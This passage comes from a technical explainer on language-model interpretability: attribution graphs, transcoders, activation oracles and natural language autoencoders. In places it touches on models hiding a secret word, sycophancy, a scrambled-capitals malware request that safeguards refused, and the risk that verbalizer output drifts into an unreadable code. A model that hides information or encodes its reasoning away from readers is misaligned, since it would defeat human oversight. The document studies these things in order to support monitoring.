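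In a simplified example where activation vectors have just two numbers, a "Texas" feature has activation 2 at the last position of the Dallas prompt. For each unit of activation, it writes (0.3, 0.1) to the MLP output of layer 5 and (0.2, 0.1) to that of layer 6, for a total of (0.5, 0.2). A "say Austin" feature reads at layer 7 with encoder direction (1, 2). The dot product of the total and this direction is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9. If the frozen normalisation divides by 1.5, then *w* = 0.6 and the edge is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

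If the "Texas" feature were active at the "Dallas" position instead, it could affect the last position only through attention. With one head that copies vectors unchanged and puts half its attention on "Dallas", the edge weight would be 0.6.

Since everything is linear, the input to "say Austin" is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose these are 1.2 from "Texas", 0.7 from "capital", 0.2 from the token "Dallas", −0.3 from a feature that promotes another city, and 0.4 from an error node, for a total of 2.2. If the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active with strength 2.2. Without the "Texas" edge, the sum would be 1.0 and the feature would be off, so an edge that supplies about half of a feature's input can determine whether the feature is active.

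Nothing feeds into an error node. In this example, 0.4 of the input has no explanation.

### From a full graph to a readable diagram

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To choose which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example the absolute values total 2.8, so "Texas" accounts for 1.2/2.8, or 43%, of the input to "say Austin". The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the output token, the path from "Texas" through it has a strength of about 0.21. Adding up paths of every length gives

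*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

where *A* is now the table of rescaled edges. The entries of *B* for the output tokens give each node's total influence on the answer.

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This usually leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. For one prompt about an invented acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a looser setting left 236. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) cuts the graph earlier, tracing back from only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

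The remaining features often play the same role in a given completion. When the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to different forms of the word "digital". Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers grouped the three features into one supernode. In diagrams of the Dallas example, boxes such as "Texas" and "say a capital" are also supernodes, which the researchers grouped by hand.

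This grouping hides how narrow the individual features are. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The label "say 'during'" therefore covers a set of features that changes from prompt to prompt, and larger transcoders made the individual features even narrower. Researchers also choose groups according to the claim they want to illustrate. A supernode for Michael Jordan included a feature that was more active on the word "synergy".

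In 2025 no automatic method could produce all the groupings the team needed. Several research teams have since tried to automate the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to cluster features into labelled supernodes, and *ADAG* (2026) groups features by their attributions and uses a language model to describe each group.

### How complete a graph is

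Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the fraction of nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The stricter replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt's tokens through features rather than error nodes.

If a chain runs from a token through two features to the output, and each node after the token gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because the error at each step reduces the share of the output that can be traced back to the token. On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders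 scored 0.78 and 0.37, so the cross-layer design helped mainly by keeping more paths unbroken from token to output. Pruned nodes also count as errors, and the 55-node acronym graph scored 0.70 for completeness.

Both scores describe the stand-in. A graph could score 1.0 on each and still show a calculation that the original model doesn't perform.

### Testing a graph on the original model

Researchers test whether the original model works as the graph suggests by changing features while it runs. They compute what a supernode's features contribute to the MLP outputs over a range of layers, alter that contribution, and let the later layers run. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each supernode in turn. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made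 the model produce words that weren't capitals. The researchers had fixed the labels and groups before measuring these effects.

In an arithmetic example, the graph for 36 + 59 has one pathway for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and taken the final digit from 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, from 6 + 6. These results support the separation of the two kinds of pathway well, but not the more detailed account of how the model computes the final digit.

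Some of the agreement in these tests is automatic. If a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, then with attention frozen, suppressing A is almost bound to lower B, because the researchers computed that edge from the same fixed weights. The main test is whether C and the word also change. The researchers also had some freedom in setting up the tests. They often had to push features to the negative of their original value or beyond, because setting them to zero did too little, and they used the layer range that produced the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, and that seems right, because neither the frozen attention nor the choice of features can guarantee that the model will output "Sacramento".

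Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also deleted each feature in the graph one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same disturbance in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences built up over further layers. Graphs therefore seem fairly good at predicting which features influence which others, but poor at predicting the size of an effect many layers away.

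Lindsey and colleagues, who built the tool, informally estimate that the method succeeds on about a quarter of prompts, which is the only figure for its success rate. They add that even when it succeeds, it captures a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Other groups have since rebuilt the method for small open models, and Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and graphs, reports that these groups reproduced many of the original findings.

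### Where attention came from

The largest gap comes from freezing attention. A graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model repeated the name because it appeared earlier. The graph omits the interesting step, how the model found the right word to repeat, which older work on attention heads could already explain in outline.

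Attribution graphs fail in the same way on multiple-choice questions. When the model is asked what year the Second World War ended and option B is 1945, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. Before the final scaling, a head's attention from one position to another is a score computed from the two activations. If we write each activation as a weighted sum of SAE features, the score splits into a sum over pairs,

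score = Σ *f*ᵢ *g*ⱼ (*u*ᵢ · *M* *v*ⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

where *f* and *u* are the feature strengths and directions at the position that is looking, *g* and *v* are those at the position it looks at, and *M* is the head's fixed matrix. Sorting the pairs by size shows which combinations drew the head's attention. The team also records how much of each edge passed through each head, so that a reader can go from an edge to the heads that carried it.

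In the "Aunt Sally" example, one set of heads marked the first "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Later heads, attending from the second "Aunt", attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the input to the important heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". In the multiple-choice example, heads attended to "correct answer" features on the text of option B, and moving those features to another option changed the model's answer.

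To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues had to use SAEs on the residual stream at each layer instead of transcoders. As a result, the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt being studied. Their method also explains the raw score for only one position at a time, although positions compete for a head's attention, so researchers still have to work out by hand why a head ignored the other positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper at ICML 2026, opens by saying that the field lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

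### Silent features, errors and single prompts

An attribution graph includes only active features, but an inactive one can be just as important. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Choosing what to compare requires a hypothesis, and part of the method's appeal was that it didn't need one.

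Error nodes sometimes hide the entire mechanism that researchers want to trace. In one example, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder had seen little text like this in training. Unusual prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards are among those researchers most want to understand.

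A graph also describes only one output token on one prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to image generators, and its graphs are narrower still. Each one explains a single feature at one layer, position and step of the generation process, rather than a whole image.

Connections that hold across prompts are hard to read from the transcoder's weights alone. The dot product of one feature's decoder with another's encoder is the same on every prompt, but millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs that are never active together still have large weights between them. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections made no sense. Weighting connections by how often the two features are active together helped, though it discards cases in which one feature always prevents the other from activating. Ameisen and colleagues found the general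 connections easy to read when they looked only at features active on two-digit addition, where they could run all 10,000 problems.

### Steps that exist only in the transcoder

A more serious worry is that a transcoder may get the right answer by the wrong method, because it stands in for a calculation and there are many ways to compute the same result. An SAE describes an activation, so a poor choice of features makes the description awkward but doesn't misstate a calculation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, admits to having underappreciated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders.

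Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of every number in a list. Two simple neurons per number do this exactly, and a transcoder trained on random lists learns them. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this list and produced the whole answer, because using one active feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty. A graph built on this transcoder would show memorisation that does not occur in the original layer.

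Training also rewards cross-layer transcoders for skipping steps in the original network's computation. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked. The first layer computes whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and the second computes whether both are true. The cross-layer transcoder they trained reproduced every output perfectly with no active features at the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The original network can't produce the answer if its second-layer neuron is deleted.

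The sparsity penalty encourages a single feature to write to several layers instead of splitting the work into steps done by different features. The penalty depends on the feature's activation times the length of all its decoder vectors joined together, and this length grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. For example, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of 2, only twice that of a feature that writes to one layer. Doing the work in several steps would add penalties for new features at later layers.

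Lange and colleagues found signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had roughly even numbers across layers. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the output came from the first two layers. This is weaker evidence than the toy network provides, because nobody knows the true circuit in these models. Cross-layer transcoders are also supposed to merge repeated features into early ones, so it is unclear how much of the shift is merging and how much is skipping.

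In the discussion of the work, one commenter cared about such skipping only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. That standard is reasonable for some purposes, but skipped steps are a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. The failure in the two-layer network removes intermediate steps, as would a memorised shortcut like Olah's. The "Texas" step in the Dallas graph is therefore unlikely to be a product of either bias, but a graph that shows a direct jump from question to answer is poor evidence that the model took no steps in between.

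As a partial remedy, Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Adding this requirement removed the memorising feature from the toy transcoder. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, since superposition should add small effects to the Jacobian that aren't worth copying.

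### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Researchers first argued for transcoders because they believed neurons were too polysemantic to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In modern models a neuron's output can be positive or negative, and they treat the two signs as separate units.

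They examined public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, neuron features made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 1B, the figures were 6% and 58%. In Qwen 3 models, neuron features accounted for 47% to 58% of activations. Early layers had far fewer neuron features, with almost none at the start of Gemma 3 4B.

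Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. At a width of 32,000 features, about 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features had a close match in the other run, compared with only about 9% of the remaining features. At a width of a million, the latter share fell to around 1%. In these transcoders, which used the top-k rule, the remaining features also tended to stay close to their random starting directions. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that SAEs with partly random directions score nearly as well as normal ones. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that transcoders with JumpReLU thresholds have a substantial number of recurring features that don't match neurons, and that they did not study these features.

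They also applied Olah's Jacobian test. The neuron features alone matched the original layer's Jacobian as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the other features alone reached about 0.05. The other features therefore add almost nothing to this measure of how the layer responds to small changes, though given Olah's point about blurring, this doesn't prove that they are artefacts.

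If transcoders mostly rediscover neurons, one could instead keep the 50 or so most active neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. Without correction, this works badly. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added one trained linear map per layer, the remaining neurons reproduced the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, but they were still clearly worse at reconstructing the MLP outputs. The comparison slightly favors neurons, because the linear maps were trained partly to match the original model's predictions, and standard transcoders are not. Even so, it shows that a good part of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

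Transcoders keep a clear advantage over neurons on fine-grained concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for the neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons at one layer, while the transcoder had features for "red" that each combined two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open whether these combinations function as units in the model.

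These results don't overturn the published graphs. The main experiments used per-layer transcoders on open models with up to 27 billion parameters, whereas the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku use a cross-layer transcoder. A preliminary look at two small cross-layer transcoders found fewer neuron features, and the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. More importantly, swapping Texas for California changed the real model's output, and findings about neurons don't change that result. The claims these results weaken least are about whole supernodes with a tested effect on the output.

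The results weaken the case for treating every node as a part of the model. Neuron features, which do correspond to neurons in the model, made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders tested. But an untested node that matches no neuron might not appear if someone retrained the transcoder from a different random start. This concern is greatest for the early layers, where at most a third of the nodes are neuron features.

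### Graphs built from neurons

The alternative is to use the neurons themselves as nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Those studies used the MLP layer's output, which already mixes the contributions of all its neurons, and many also used a noisy method to estimate which units matter. Using the neurons' activations from before that mixing made the resulting circuits about a hundred times smaller.

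Their own method simplifies only the calculation of credit and leaves the model's forward calculation unchanged. As in a transcoder graph, they treat attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants. They also freeze part of each neuron's nonlinearity, and where a neuron multiplies two quantities, they halve the credit so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. The method needs no training and has no error nodes, because it uses the model's own neuron activations.

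Arora and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next verb should be plural. They kept the most important neurons and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of its preference for the right verb form. Agreement in template sentences is a simple behaviour, and more varied behaviours may need many more neurons. But they also repeated the Dallas study on the chat version of the model and found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

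Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones mix several meanings. With 10 to 100 active units per token, neuron graphs also had lower replacement scores than graphs from Google DeepMind's public Gemma transcoders, though not lower than those from top-k transcoders. Neurons also take more care to label, because the same neuron can respond to unrelated things when its activation is positive and when it is negative. In a comparison on 100 prompts about capitals, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) keeps the top 150 neurons per graph and describes each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Because attention patterns are still frozen, a neuron graph of the "Aunt Sally" prompt would leave out the same step as the original graph did.

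## How a model is trained to describe activations in words, and what it leaves out

Feature lists and attribution graphs give the reader short labels to interpret, while natural language activation explanations are written in ordinary prose. To produce an explanation, researchers put an activation into a language model as if it were part of the prompt, and the model writes about it.

### Pasting an activation into a prompt

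Two copies of the same model have residual streams of the same size, so a researcher can copy an activation from one run and paste it into another. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes the general method, in which the researcher chooses a prompt, position, model and layer to copy from, and another of each to paste into. For the Dallas prompt, the researcher might copy the activation at "is" from a middle layer and paste it over a placeholder in a second prompt that asks what the placeholder means. *SelfIE* (2024) uses the same idea to have a model explain its own hidden states in words.

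Patchscopes and SelfIE involve no training, so the model hasn't learned to interpret a middle-layer activation put in place of a word, and the results are usually poor. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took the last activation from short texts and asked about each text's gist and one of its details. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes scored 0.027 and SelfIE 0.120 on a scale from 0 to 1. An activation oracle, which is trained, scored 0.423.

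### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the model they wanted to study. They built on LatentQA, a 2024 method that had been tried only on narrow tasks.

The user's prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation *v* to whatever the oracle holds at the matching placeholder, *h*:

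*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

The double bars mean length. If *h* = (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* = (0, 20), the oracle receives (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The scaling gives activations from different layers the same strength, so the user doesn't have to adjust anything.

Training needs questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). The assistant might have instructions to talk like a pirate, and the oracle has to describe its tone from the activations.
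- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, for instance on whether a statement is true.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Any text can supply these, and they made up about 600,000 of the examples.

Adding each kind of data generally improved the results, even on tasks unlike any in training. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports, then gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for the open models gave the right answer about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. The score is low, but the facts were not in the prompt, so the oracles must have got some of them from the activations.

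An oracle's answers depend on how the user phrases the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. In one test of why a model had given a bad answer, they compared an open question with a leading one that asked whether the motive was ethical concern.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem with yes-or-no questions. Oracles made from Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than guessing. But the gap between its internal scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases where "Yes" was correct from those where "No" was correct with an AUC of 0.83, so the oracle had information that a user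 reading only its answers would have missed.

The most worrying early result came from Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*. They gave a model maths problems, some complete and some missing a necessary detail, and found neutral phrases that appeared in its reasoning on both kinds. The model's state should have differed between the two kinds even where the wording was identical, but the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. An oracle trained mostly to recover nearby words may well recover them and answer from them, a problem known as text inversion. In another test, Jakkli and colleagues rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic.

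Bauer and colleagues tried to fix this mainly by writing better questions. They had a language model cut a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, this raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. They also trained on the target model's own reasoning instead of web text, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the added vector. All the changes together raised the score to 0.435. They describe the gains in capability as marginal but those in usability as substantial.

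Giving the oracle more activations also helps. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a later method that feeds activations from each layer of the target model into the corresponding layer of the oracle.

### From an activation to a paragraph and back

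Oracle training is limited to questions that researchers can already answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this limit by using the activation itself to score descriptions. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and if it succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

The verbalizer is a model that describes an activation in words, such as the activation at "is" in the Dallas prompt, taken from a layer *l* somewhat past the middle of the target model. It starts as a copy of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the activation to length 1, multiply it by a fixed constant, and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of one special token's embedding. The rest of the prompt is always the same and contains an instruction to describe the vector in four or five snippets of text.

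The constant is large. For open models, a good value is about the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer, which is far longer than a typical word embedding. The team suspects that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers with little change and reaches the layers that can use it.

The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after layer *l*. It reads the explanation inside a second fixed prompt, which presents the explanation as a text to summarise. The researchers take the activation at the last token, multiply it by a learned matrix and add a learned constant vector (an affine map). Šekrst and Geld explain that this last step is necessary because the activation is the reconstructor's state after reading a description, while the aim is to recover the target's state after reading the original text.

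The reconstructor never receives the original prompt, so anything it knows about this particular activation has to come from the explanation. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over many activations and explanations:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *h* is the scaled activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction. This is the error term of a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths.

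Training is harder than for a sparse autoencoder because the explanation is made of words. In a sparse autoencoder, a slight change to the encoder slightly changes the reconstruction, so we can use calculus to work out how to adjust the encoder. This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because it chooses between separate words and can't change a word slightly. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the negative of the squared error as its reward. The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the true activation from the explanation.

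### One group of explanations

For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, which samples several explanations of the same activation and compares them with each other. Here is an invented group of four explanations for the Dallas activation.

| Explanation | Squared error | Reward | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography fact, about to name a city in Texas | 0.10 | −0.10 | +1.34 |
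| Sentence about the capital of a US state | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.45 |
| Encyclopedia text about American cities | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| Opening of a news report | 0.40 | −0.40 | −1.34 |

The average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.112. Each explanation's relative score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the words of the first two explanations, and less likely to produce those of the other two, when it next gets a similar activation. In the same step, the reconstructor trains on all four explanations, each paired with the true activation.

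The score applies to a whole explanation, so if the first one had also included the false claim that the text mentions Houston, training would have reinforced that claim too. The verbalizer would learn to drop the claim only over many groups, and only if it made reconstruction worse.

The loss does not require the text to be English or to mean anything to a human, so the two halves could end up using a code that people cannot read. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. One safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The penalty keeps the text close to its starting style, which helps only if that style is readable. Even with the penalty, writing quality fell steadily over training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also put the reward on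 a logarithmic scale, for a reason that no longer applies. Informal tests suggest that removing the logarithm would give better writing for the same reconstruction quality.

### The warm start

An unmodified copy of the target model produces nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary supervised training. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe the text up to that point. They train the verbalizer to produce the description from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

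This warm start usually gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the evaluated NLAs. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount.

The instructions ask Claude for the four or five features that would matter most to a language model predicting the next words, and tell it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Claude sees the text but not the activation, so its descriptions are guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt steers Claude toward certain answers and must introduce biases, which they did not study carefully. The format of the descriptions persists through all the later training. When an explanation reads like a report of a model's thoughts, that is partly because Claude wrote the training examples that way, so the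 tone is not evidence about the activation.

### What an FVE of 0.7 means

FVE compares the NLA's error with the error of always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared distance from the mean)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the NLA reconstructs the first as (0.9, 0.3) and the second as (0.4, 0.8), the squared errors are 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The average error is 0.15, so the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

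FVE weights each direction by how much activations vary along it. The topic and genre of a text may account for a lot of that variation, and the value of one number in a calculation for hardly any, even if the researcher cares about that number. An FVE of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of what the explanation says is true, or that the explanation covers 70% of what the activations represent.

The FVE also depends on which activations it is computed over. Suppose the prompts are all very similar, and their activations lie at an average squared distance of only 0.05 from their mean. With the same average error of 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.05 = −2. An NLA can therefore score well on general text but reconstruct the activations of similar prompts less accurately than always guessing their mean would.

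As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes, researchers validate the released NLAs using the same quantity that training optimises. They need other tests to find out whether the explanations are useful.

### Asking a question or not

A verbalizer isn't given a question, so it can reveal things researchers would not have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to users who had written in English. The NLA's explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led an oracle to reveal this. If they had asked whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, a "yes" would have been weaker evidence, because the oracle could have guessed it from the question.

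I think this is right but incomplete, because suggestion also influences a verbalizer's output. The warm start trained it to mention certain kinds of things. A researcher who reads hundreds of explanations and remembers the striking one has also made a selection, at a later stage.

A researcher who wants to know one specific thing, such as what language a text is in, can ask an oracle, which has to give an answer. An explanation may not mention the language, because it has fewer than 500 tokens and training fills them with whatever helps reconstruction most. It is hard to tell what such an omission means. A researcher can therefore read explanations to form a hypothesis, then follow it up by asking an oracle a specific question, ideally in several wordings.

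The skills overlap somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers to answer questions, and the resulting oracles did better than ones with no earlier training on activations. However, first training the model to reproduce the words that came before an activation was simpler, took less compute and often worked about as well.

Some hybrid methods let users ask questions about an activation but try to make the answers easier to check. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) adds a bottleneck: an encoder compresses the activation into a sparse set of concepts, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and a decoder answers questions using only those concepts. The encoder and decoder first train together on web text, where the decoder uses the concepts to predict what comes next, so no one has to label the data. A user can then see which concepts were active when the decoder gave its answer.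 However, the decoder can't use any information from the activation that the concepts leave out.

Zhao and colleagues use written text as the bottleneck. One model turns the activation into text without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from that text alone. If an answer is wrong, a reader can check whether the text contained the needed fact. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this method scored 0.608 on the test where the oracle scored 0.423 and the best earlier method scored 0.492. But training rewarded the first model for recovering the source text, so the result shows that it is good at recovering what a model has read. The result doesn't show whether it would reveal anything about how the model interpreted what it read. The extra training also raised the share of outputs made up largely of repeated phrases from under 1% to 28%.

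### More layers and more positions

A standard NLA reads one activation, from one layer at one token. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked at what this misses in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their baseline NLA was trained only on layer 24, but for some models that were hiding a secret word, it named the word more reliably from an earlier layer's activation than from layer 24's.

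They then trained a verbalizer that receives activations from 28 layers, 8 to 35, while the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. This verbalizer roughly matched or beat the baseline on every test. Having the reconstructor rebuild several layers brought no clear benefit.

To bring in earlier tokens, Bazzani and Mossing added one more input, a weighted average of all the earlier layer-24 activations, with weights that depend on the current activation (attention pooling). This helped on one test and made little difference on the others. When they used a more direct method, feeding in twelve consecutive activations, the explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. They also trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of the text, without an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for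 this NLA. Much of a high FVE can therefore come from copying the recent text, which a researcher already has.

Another option is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average, so that a long transcript needs fewer explanations. Whether this works depends on how the information is spread across the text. The secret word mostly showed up at the start of the model's reply, so averaging diluted it. When the model made up a fact, signs of this appeared throughout the made-up passage, and averaging made them clearer until the averaged stretch grew longer than the passage.

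The choice of token also matters for standard NLAs. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to twelve models with a secret word, and the explanations named the word at only 14% to 27% of positions. The NLAs were trained on the original models rather than the altered ones. This seems fairly safe, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss of FVE on lightly fine-tuned copies.

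### Scores that peak early

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations contain information that the model itself fails to report. They picked three facts that could help a model predict the next word: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or only NLA explanations of a few activations from the document. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate with the explanations than with the document.

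This is some of the better evidence that NLAs can reveal latent knowledge, meaning information that is in the activations but not in the model's answers. But it shows only that the information can be recovered, not that Qwen3-8B uses it. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better just by reading the documents, so an investigator with access to such a model would not have needed the NLA here.

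Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a maths answer fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that later training replaces such information with details that are more useful for reconstruction but less useful to a reader.

Scores on the secret-word test, however, kept improving for most of training, which suggests that the verbalizer was still learning to report something the loss did reward. Scores stayed flat on the tests of bloggers' ages and of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, perhaps because the activations do not contain much more to report about either. A short final training phase that rewarded true claims made the explanations more accurate.

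By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier found that scores on five tests rose along with FVE in three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one classification test). The models and tests differ, so the two sets of results can both be right. But even in that earlier work, when the team turned NLA checkpoints into oracles, the one from the warm start sometimes did better than those with more training. On this evidence, a rising FVE is not a good enough reason to keep training an NLA, or to prefer one NLA over another.

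### Can explanations show unspoken reasoning?

A model that has to answer immediately must do any reasoning inside its layers. In *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested whether NLAs can reveal this reasoning. They gave three open models about 900 competition maths problems to answer immediately, and read the NLA explanation of the activation just before each answer.

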